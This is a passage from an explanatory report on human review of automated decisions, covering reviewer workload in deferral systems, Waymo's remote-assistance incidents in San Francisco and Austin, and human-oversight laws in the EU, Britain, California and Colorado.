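The second result is that two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review to reach the same target. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence score, and a policy determined which answers went to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of questions and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For the systems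 to meet a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

Two systems can make the same number of errors but differ in how well their confidence scores identify those errors. If most errors have low scores, clinicians can correct them by reviewing relatively few answers. Over 10,000 questions, the two systems would differ by 960 reviews, which could determine whether a team stays within its capacity.

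The percentages also depend on how accurate the clinicians are, and Chatrath and colleagues' method relies on a model of human oversight specified in advance. Less accurate clinicians correct fewer errors per review, so the system must defer more cases to reach the same target. If clinicians also became less accurate as they reviewed more, as in Turan's simulation of an approver, the target might become unreachable.

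### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

An operator who can't run an experiment may still be able to estimate the benefit of deferral from records. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) describes two ways to do this.

If the software records its own answer on every case, even those it defers, the operator can compare that answer with the reviewer's. On a dataset of posts labelled for hate speech, human annotators were right 29.5 percentage points more often than the software on the 10% of posts it ranked highest for deferral. Across all posts, their advantage was only 1.9 points. On photographs of galaxies, the software was right on about 84% and people on about 74%, and even deferring only the 10% ranked highest brought no statistically significant gain.

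These datasets came with correct labels. In ordinary moderation, the reviewer's decision often serves as the correct answer, so it can never be counted as wrong and deferral always seems to help. Measuring whether deferral helps therefore requires a second, independent judgement.

The other method, regression discontinuity, works when the software's answers on deferred cases are missing. It relies on a threshold that separates nearly identical cases. Suppose a system gives each case a risk score from 0 to 100 and defers those that score 50 or more. A case that scores 49 is much like one that scores 50, but the system decides the first and a person decides the second.

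The operator takes 500 cases from just below the threshold and 500 from just above, and has independent experts determine the correct decisions. If the system was right on 425 of the first group (85%) and reviewers were right on 460 of the second (92%), deferring a case near the threshold raises the chance of a correct decision by about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. In practice, analysts fit a line to the results on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. This accounts for cases getting harder as the score rises.

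The gap is misleading if anything else changes at the threshold. Fraudsters who learn where the threshold is may keep their payments just below it. An operator that finds errors through appeals below the threshold and through expert checks above it would also see a gap that the reviewers didn't cause.

Even a sound estimate applies only near the threshold. Suppose these were the true accuracy rates at three scores.

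| Risk score | System | Reviewers | Effect of deferring 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 93% | 2 more errors |
| 50 (the threshold) | 85% | 92% | 7 fewer errors |
| 80 | 65% | 85% | 20 fewer errors |

The 7-point estimate is far too low for cases that score 80 and has the wrong sign for cases that score 30. The records can't be used to correct it, because reviewers never see the cases that score 30, and the system's answers for the cases that score 80 are missing.

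The estimate also applies only to the current workload. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 cases a day, and the operator lowers the threshold to send them 500 more. At the old workload, review would have improved accuracy on the new cases by an average of 5 points, preventing 25 errors a day. But if the extra work makes reviewers 4 points less accurate on every case, review improves accuracy on the new cases by only 1 point, which prevents 5 errors, and reviewers make 40 more errors on the original 1,000. Overall, the change adds 35 errors a day.

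The comparison did not reveal this because the cases on both sides of the threshold came from the same days, when reviewers had the same workload. The method assumes that deferring one case doesn't affect the outcome of any other. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* states this assumption in a footnote and leaves the effect of deferral on people's behaviour to future work.

The same assumption affects the choice of threshold. The paper suggests that overall accuracy is highest where the gap is zero, because reviewers and software then do equally well on the next case. In its simulated data, accuracy peaked when the system deferred half the cases, and the gap there was close to zero. But if reviewers become less accurate with more work, an operator who lowers the threshold until the gap disappears will defer too many cases. In the four-band example with overloaded reviewers,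 the operator would send 1,125 cases a day to review, although 1,000 would give the fewest errors.

To find the better threshold, the operator would have to repeat the comparison at several workloads, which the random staffing changes described earlier would provide. A threshold that moves with the backlog can't replace this repetition, because although it produces estimates at many scores, each score goes with a different backlog. The operator then can't tell whether the benefit changed because the cases were different or because the reviewers were busier.

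## Investigations of robotaxis that asked remote staff for help

An investigation can sometimes show what a reviewer saw or answered in a particular case, which company totals rarely do. Regulators have investigated two incidents in which Waymo's cars requested help from remote agents. In San Francisco in December 2025, agents couldn't answer quickly enough, and about three weeks later in Austin, Texas, an agent gave a wrong answer.

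### How a car asks for help

When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, it can send a question to a remote agent. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car reaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern and sends a question about which lane they close. The agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it to see how the scene developed, and look at a 3D view of what the car has detected.

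The agent can answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. The car checks a proposed path against what its sensors detect before following it. If the car can't continue even with advice, Waymo sends someone to collect it.

Seven companies, including Waymo and the driverless-truck company Aurora (2026), described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Waymo's system assigns each request to an available agent with the right certification, who then returns to a shared pool. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing. Waymo's cars also send some requests as an extra check when they could confidently proceed alone, so a request doesn't always mean a car is stuck.

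Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo's agents can't drive its cars, which limits what they can do in an emergency. Waymo does have a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 the company had never used it outside training. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a police officer got into the car and drove it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

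### Why the number of cars per agent doesn't give the workload

In February 2026, about 70 Waymo agents served 3,000 cars. Their workload depended on the number of cars, how often the cars asked for help, and how long each request took.

Waymo said its fleet drove just over four million miles a week, which is about 340 miles an hour for each agent on duty. Suppose an agent spends 30 seconds on each request.

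| Average distance between requests | Requests per agent per hour | Work per agent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 3.4 | 1.7 minutes |
| 20 miles | 17 | 8.5 minutes |
| 5 miles | 68 | 34 minutes |

All three rows have the same number of cars per agent, but the agents in the last row have 20 times as much work as those in the first. The distances and the 30 seconds are assumptions, because Waymo treats the frequency of requests as confidential.

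An hourly average also doesn't show busy periods. Waymo tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to decide how many agents it needs, which works as long as demand follows a familiar pattern. The shared pool helps when one city is unusually busy, since agents can take requests from anywhere. But if total demand exceeds the pool's capacity, a surge in one city could delay answers in the others. Not every agent is certified to take every request, which further reduces the number available.

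### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The company said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go.

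| Approximate time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic lights were already dark, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. |
| 3 PM | Waymo began to call cars back because its own facilities had lost power. |
| 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and agents took longer to answer. |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park the cars or return them to depots. |

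Service resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the commission's definition, a car cannot proceed without outside help. The stops averaged nearly two per car and totaled at least 53 hours. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, so people had to retrieve a car at most 63 times.

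The 96% figure is reassuring evidence that the cars could recover, but it is a poor measure of the disruption they caused. A car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes before driving on counts the same as one that waited two minutes in a side street.

Waymo cautions that not all the stops involved dark signals. Some resulted from heavy traffic or other drivers' erratic behaviour, and some from routine causes, such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than 23 per 100 crossings.

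The city's account of the day was worse than Waymo's. According to The Voice of San Francisco, emergency management director Mary Ellen Carroll told a hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately. Her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. Carroll also said city responders had to move many of the stalled cars, whereas Waymo's filing mentions only two that first responders moved. She may have been including cars moved by other city staff or over a longer period.

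The hotline is for emergency services, so the 53 minutes doesn't measure how long the cars waited. Waymo says only that the cars waited longer than is typical. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo's Sam Cooper conceded at the hearing that the company "did not perform well" and said it now keeps a line open to the city during large events.

### Why the requests piled up

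On an ordinary day, robotaxis have trouble at junctions for largely unrelated reasons, but a blackout leads hundreds of them to request help for the same reason at nearly the same time.

The total amount of work may have been manageable. If each of the 7,000 crossings had led to one 30-second request, the agents would have had about 58 hours of work. Seventy agents with nothing else to do could have finished that in 50 minutes. So the requests probably arrived in a short burst, took much longer than 30 seconds, or required a certification that only some agents had. The cars may also have asked about other things, such as blocked lanes, and agents still had to serve Waymo's other cities.

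A short burst of requests can cause delays long after it ends. A hypothetical team can answer 1,000 requests an hour and normally receives 600. If it receives 2,000 in one hour, 1,000 are still waiting at the end of that hour, and a car that joins the queue at that point waits an hour for its answer. Once demand returns to normal, the team needs two and a half hours to clear the backlog.

If the operator notices the surge after ten minutes and halves the number of new requests, only about 170 requests are waiting at the end of the hour, and the team clears them in 25 minutes. Doubling the number of agents at that point instead would clear the backlog even faster, but the operator would need trained people ready to start immediately.

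Unanswered requests may also have led to more requests. Waymo acknowledges that cars waiting for agents added to congestion, and it lists congestion among the reasons its cars stopped. The simpler models of deferral omit this feedback because in them a delay harms only the delayed case and the cases behind it in the queue.

The delays were more harmful because the cars stood still while they waited for an answer. That is a cautious response to a wait of a few seconds, but a car that stands still for minutes becomes an obstacle. The cars try to pull over if their connection to the agents fails, but in the blackout the connection seems to have worked and the agents were too busy, so some cars stayed where they were.

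Aurora's safety requirements include that a truck must be able to reach safety, for example by pulling off the freeway, if a remote assistant doesn't respond, whatever the reason. A robotaxi could similarly stop waiting after a set time and look for somewhere to park, though it might not find anywhere in gridlock.

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask for help less often. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests about dark signals. It also added an alert that warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. But a rule that suits a small fleet can generate more requests than the agents can handle once the fleet has grown. A threshold for requesting help that rises with the backlog, as in the models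 described earlier, would reduce requests without waiting for anyone to notice the surge.

Marking the area of a power cut gives a car better evidence that a signal is dead, so the car is less likely to be wrong without help. Relaxing the checks makes the car ask less often with the same evidence, which raises the risk of a mistake. The size of that increase depends on how often agents used to stop a car from making a mistake. If they approved 999 of every 1,000 requests, dropping the check would lose one useful warning per 1,000 requests, but if they approved 900, it would lose 100.

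Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who led the hearing, wanted Waymo to expand its staff and be able to call on many more people in an emergency. That would preserve the checks, but most of the extra people would have nothing to do on ordinary days and would need regular practice to keep their certification.

Waymo cars stalled again and caused gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Crowds and closed streets can stop a car even when traffic signals are working, so the stalls don't show whether the changes made after the blackout would work in another blackout.

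### The Austin school bus

In Texas, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals on an undivided road. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident on the morning of 12 January 2026.

At about 7:55 AM, in daylight and clear weather, a bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

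The Waymo car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including the Waymo car, and none crashed.

The car had good reason to ask for help, and it waited safely for the answer. The reviewer answered incorrectly, which led the car to break the law. Deferral therefore made the outcome worse than if the car had stayed stopped until the bus withdrew its stop arms.

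It is less certain that the car would have done better by deciding alone. Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update software that could make them pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. Without the agent's answer, this car might have waited correctly or driven on anyway.

The incident also shows a limit of the claim that cars will reject bad advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. Here the agent supplied a fact that the car's software could not determine with confidence, and the car had no obvious way to check the answer. When a system requests help because its evidence is weak, that evidence is also a poor safeguard against a wrong reply.

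The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither explanation looks likely. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo described the staff with foreign licences as working in the Philippines. Messages between Waymo's cars and its US centres typically take about 150 milliseconds each way. That delay would hardly matter when the bus was stationary with its stop arms extended.

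Nothing published shows that workload caused the error. The NTSB's account doesn't give the number of requests the agent had handled that morning, the time spent on this one, or the quality of the video. Another possible cause is the prevalence effect. If agents usually see this question when a bus has its signals off, they may come to expect the answer to be "No". Investigators could test these explanations with the agent's log, the recorded video and the answers to similar requests.

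The NTSB published its preliminary account in March 2026 and gave no probable cause. It was still investigating school bus incidents in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has also scrutinised the software. In an email published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 reported incidents in Austin. The school district wanted Waymo to stop operating when children commonly travelled to and from school. That would have prevented these cases from arising, regardless of whether the software or remote staff decided them. The car in the January incident was on the road at one of those times.

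In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a software update. The inquiry will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo as replying that it has improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

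A count of incidents doesn't show how many were caused by software errors and how many by remote agents' errors. Better software or more frequent deferral might help when the software wrongly classifies passing as allowed, but more frequent deferral could make things worse when the agent wrongly tells the car to pass. Regulators would need to know for each incident whether the car requested help, what answer it received, and what it would have done without one.

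### Senator Markey's report

In February 2026 Senator Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office reported in March that all seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help. It found that Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas and the only one where a substantial share of remote staff had no US driving licence, and that connection delays varied between companies. The Austin incident led his office to doubt whether vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

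The refusal matters most for judging workload. Markey had asked how often vehicles request help and what share of sessions change the vehicle's plan. The request rate, together with the time per request, would show how busy the staff are. The share of sessions that change the plan would give a rough idea of how much their answers add, though a changed plan isn't always better.

Waymo replied that the number of requests is a trade secret and a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. May Mobility argued that companies measure requests differently, so comparisons could mislead. These are reasonable objections to ranking the companies by a single number, but weaker reasons for withholding the figures from a regulator, who could ask each company how many requests agents answered, how long each took, and how long the longest waits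 were.

Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. The company presents this as progress, but the figures don't show whether its staff have less work, because the share could have fallen as other kinds of request increased.

The report emphasizes connection delays. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo's averaged 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, while May Mobility's worst case was 500. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

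For remote advice, the wait for a free agent can matter far more than the delay caused by distance. A round trip between a Waymo car and an agent in the Philippines takes about half a second, less than 0.5% of the shortest stop counted in the San Francisco blackout. Moving every agent to California would have done little for cars whose requests were still in the queue.

The companies were more open about working hours.

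| Company | Typical shift | Breaks and rules on fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks away from the desk |
| May Mobility | About 8 hours, including breaks | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two 15-minute breaks, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| Waymo | 9 hours | Agents can log out when tired, and the system reassigns their work |

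Aurora's shifts are long enough to include the late hours when errors peaked among remote radiologists. But a radiologist reads scans almost continuously, while a remote assistant may have long gaps between requests. Judging the assistants' workload therefore requires the number of requests as well as the length of shifts.

Waymo measures its agents on correctness and the time they take to handle requests. It withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. Timing agents could make them hurry when many cars are waiting, while the risk of being taken off live work for a wrong answer could make them more cautious. The effect of these rules depends on whether managers make allowances for difficult requests and busy periods, which the letters don't cover.

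### Rules on remote staff

No federal standards governed remote assistance when Senator Markey's office published its report. He asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office also promised a bill with standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting. The reporting standards would help most with questions about workload if they covered the number of requests and agents' response times.

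In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would set national standards to stop driverless vehicles from obstructing emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Texas already has new regulations that require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

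At the San Francisco hearing, Mahmood contrasted the time city staff spent on hold with a 30-second limit that he said California law requires. Unlike a fixed number of staff, a limit on response times accounts for demand, because a company has to add people or reduce requests when more arrive. But a time limit would not have corrected the Austin agent's wrong answer, and it could encourage hurried ones, so a regulator would also need to check accuracy.

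Waymo opposes fixed response times for a related service, in which staff help passengers. It told the California commission that staffing and response times may change as fleets grow and the cars become able to handle more problems without help. It also argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in that proceeding.

A bill in Washington, DC, deals most directly with the workload of remote staff. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, describes a November 2026 version that would let the city's regulator limit remote operators' hours, require them to hold a driving licence, and set the number of operators per vehicle. The council had not adopted the bill by then.

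A minimum number of operators per vehicle would be easy to enforce but might not prevent overload. A company could meet the minimum and still overload its staff if its vehicles sent too many requests. If they sent very few, the company would have to pay operators to wait. A minimum that is more than enough on an ordinary day may also be far too low when traffic lights fail.

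## What the law requires of the person who reviews

The main laws on automated decisions in the EU, Britain, California and Colorado require reviewers to be competent and to have the authority to overrule the system. None limits how many cases a reviewer handles, and only Colorado's new rules mention the reviewer's time. The Washington robotaxi bill, by contrast, would let a regulator set the number of remote operators per vehicle.

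Suppose a firm uses software to sort job applications. The software rejects the weakest, advances the strongest and defers 400 a day to two reviewers, who work seven hours each. If they take no breaks, they have 2.1 minutes per application.

None of these laws makes a two-minute review illegal in itself. But a court or regulator could decide that the software really made the 400 decisions, because the reviewers had time only to confirm its answers. The firm would then owe applicants duties it may have assumed it could avoid.

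The average alone wouldn't be conclusive, because the reviewers might spend one minute on each of 320 applications that lack a required licence and six and a half minutes on each of the other 80. But software that defers only difficult applications would send them few that take only a minute.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask someone at the firm to intervene and can contest the decision.

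A decision with real human involvement falls outside the article, so firms have a reason to put a person in the process. In guidelines from 2018, EU data protection authorities required this involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum review time or maximum caseload.

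In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to rely on a person who decides only in name. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low enough.

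Nobody reviews the applicants whom the firm's software rejects outright, so those rejections are solely automated and are lawful only if one of the three exceptions applies. According to the 2018 guidelines, a business that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post may have to sift them by machine.

For the 400 deferred applications, a court would ask how closely the two reviewers follow the score. Deferral may help the firm, because a score in the middle of the range doesn't point clearly to either answer. But if the software also displays a recommendation, and the reviewers are hurried and nearly always accept it, a court could find that they draw strongly on it.

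### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them. Most global companies now have until December 2027 to comply, according to *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026).

Article 14 requires the company that makes the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an answer, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support".

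The act's requirement that reviewers have "support" is the closest it comes to addressing workload. A regulator could argue that reviewers with two minutes per application lack that support, especially if the maker's instructions assume a longer review. The firm could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources. McClune complains that nobody has explained how to carry out or enforce this oversight, or who should do it.

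Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely by their face or another biometric feature. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. Even in this case, the article doesn't limit how many matches the two people confirm in a day.

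In other situations the act requires oversight of the system, but a person doesn't have to decide every case, so deferral is compatible with it. Human review can release a firm from Article 22 of the GDPR, but not from the act. Some systems on the high-risk list are exempt from the duties for high-risk systems if they don't materially influence decisions. That exemption never covers systems that profile people, which include software that scores job applicants.

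### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The act doesn't define "meaningful", but firms must consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and ministers can add detail by regulation.

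The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its earlier guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh a system's recommendation against all the available data and any other relevant factors. They should also have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

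The consequences are milder in Britain than in the EU. British firms may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they tell those people, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The firm would break the law if it wrongly treated the 400 decisions as human ones and denied applicants these safeguards. It could avoid that risk by offering the safeguards to everyone.

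### California's three conditions

California's rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists the three conditions for "human involvement". The reviewer has to understand what the technology's output means and how to use it, consider it along with any other relevant information, and have the power to change the decision based on that review.

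Time matters only because it affects whether a reviewer can meet the second condition. A reviewer with two minutes could look at a score and skim a CV, but would struggle to also analyse references and work samples. If the reviewers don't meet this condition, the firm counts as using the software without human involvement, and the rules apply if the firm is large enough. One of the three size tests is annual revenue above about $28 million.

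A covered business must normally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it, but Zweifel-Keegan describes an exception for software used only to assess candidates' ability to do the job, provided it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The firm might therefore have to tell applicants about its software and give them access to information about the decision, but not have to offer a human appeal.

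### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 but never implemented it. A narrower replacement, signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The new law applies to organisations of any size that use software to "materially influence" important decisions about people, including hiring. To count as material influence, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect the outcome.

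It is hard to tell whether a score influenced a reviewer who also had other information. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible tests. Under the stricter one, a score would count unless its effect was trivial. An employer could prove that the score had no influence by showing, for example, that the reviewer had recorded a judgement before seeing it. Under the looser test, a score would count only if it was a substantial factor. The employer could point to an independent review of other information by someone who had the authority to decide and understood the subject well enough. Neither test's list of evidence included how long the reviewer spent on the case.

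The department chose the looser test in October and adopted its rules on 19 November. The list now includes the reviewer's time. Under the adopted text, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a rank, score, classification or recommendation that software produces about a person is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the employer reviews it before or during that decision.

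An employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output and "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so. The decision-maker must also have had expertise in the subject and the authority to conduct that review. A decision that went against the output is further evidence.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead picks whichever candidate the software ranked first and checks no other information, the employer can't rebut the presumption.

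"Reasonably necessary" doesn't specify a number of minutes, so the time presumably depends on what is being reviewed. Two minutes may be enough to check a licence but not to assess a portfolio. If a proper review takes ten minutes, two reviewers can complete 84 a day, and the firm would need eight more people to review all 400.

If the firm can't rebut the presumption, the law covers its software for the deferred applications. According to Staney, the firm must send each rejected candidate a disclosure within 30 days and answer requests for more information within 15. If a candidate asks for human review, the firm must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. It would need these procedures anyway for the applicants its software rejects outright, since no reviewer looks at their applications.

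The right to human review creates a second queue. If the firm rejects 360 of the 400 deferred applicants and 5% of those rejected ask for a review, it receives 18 requests a day. At 30 minutes each, they take nine hours, more than one reviewer's full day. The firm can't use AI to shorten these reviews, because AI "may not assist" in them. Reviewers under pressure may be tempted to break that rule. McClune cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do it.

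The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the adopted rules set out when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). This may protect a small employer from more requests than it can handle, but it could also let an overloaded firm offer less review to the people most likely to have received a hurried decision.

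In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that October's draft rules set stricter requirements for these reviews than the law does. By this account, the law requires only that the reviewer be trained and have the authority to override the decision. The person who made the original decision could therefore also review it, but people may be reluctant to reverse themselves. A firm with two reviewers could have each check the other's cases, although colleagues may also be reluctant to contradict each other.

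The Chamber also objected to the presumption itself, which in October's draft applied when the decision-maker reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the system would trigger the presumption, which could discourage firms from paying for review at all.

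The first part of that objection is sound. If the software and a reviewer each make the right choice on 90% of applications, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% even if the reviewer never sees the software's answer. The adopted wording that Staney quotes no longer requires agreement, but this makes the presumption broader, because it applies whenever the employer reviews the score. Whether the presumption will discourage firms from reviewing depends on how easily a careful firm can rebut it.

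A firm could also stop showing reviewers the score. In the wildlife-photograph experiment, people did better when they knew only that the machine had deferred than when they also saw its prediction, so hiding the score might improve decisions as well as the firm's legal position. The software would still have some influence, because a reviewer who knows that it deferred an application also knows roughly where the score fell. The Colorado law exempts tools that people use solely to route or organise information for human review, so software that also rejects applicants by itself is very unlikely to qualify.

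A federal court suspended enforcement of the law on 27 April 2026 in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, according to the National Law Review. Staney reports that the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. After that, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and firms have 60 days to correct a violation.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials may overrule the machine, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. He concluded that all three kinds rest on the untested assumption that people can do the oversight the policies assign them.

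He argues that policies that rely on human review provide a false sense of security, because the evidence suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and training or explanations have not reliably fixed this. In his view, such policies also help agencies adopt algorithms too flawed to use alone, because having a person involved makes the algorithms seem acceptable. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's maker can blame the official who approved the result.

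Poland's job centres fit this account. A rule that required only the formal power to overrule the algorithm would have found nothing wrong there.

Sample notices in the August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* raise a similar concern. In one, an employer tells a worker who missed a promotion that an automated system helped make the decision and that two people reviewed it. The worker can't tell whether they spent two minutes or an hour on the review, but may be less likely to challenge the decision because two people seem to have checked it.

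Green proposes that government agencies should have to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. Private employers have no equivalent public process, but a regulator could still require the same evidence from them.

### Whether proof of review answers him

One reply to Green is that the law can require firms to prove that oversight works. Colorado's rules partly do this. Staney quotes a warning from the law firm Fisher Phillips that saying a person made the final call "is not, by itself, a rebuttal". The evidence about time also gives regulators a reason to ask how many cases each reviewer handled. A firm whose reviewers had 2.1 minutes per application would have to explain how they examined anything besides the score.

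However, the Colorado evidence concerns the conditions of review, not its results. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment would probably have met every condition on Colorado's list, yet the failing system still misled them. A rule about time and authority would catch the worst cases of overload, but Green's first step is therefore still needed.

Evidence that reviewers sometimes overrule the software has the same weakness. It shows that they don't simply copy the score, but in the face-matching experiment by Carragher and Hancock, most of the errors people made came from overruling correct answers. A firm that wanted to look compliant could encourage its reviewers to disagree more often, which could make their decisions worse.

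In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on the Colorado rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what human reviewers considered. These records would let a rejected applicant see whether the reviewer had read the document that mattered, but they would take time to write. Thirty seconds of notes on each of the 400 applications would use 200 of the reviewers' 840 minutes and leave 1.6 minutes per application for the review.

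A direct test would measure how many of the software's mistakes reviewers catch. This is difficult in hiring because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. The firm could instead plant applications with factual errors, such as a qualification the software has misread. Planting five a day for 40 days would give 200. If reviewers caught 180, the detection rate would be 90%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The firm could also compare busy days with quiet ones to learn whether 400 applications are too many. None of the rules described here requires such a test.

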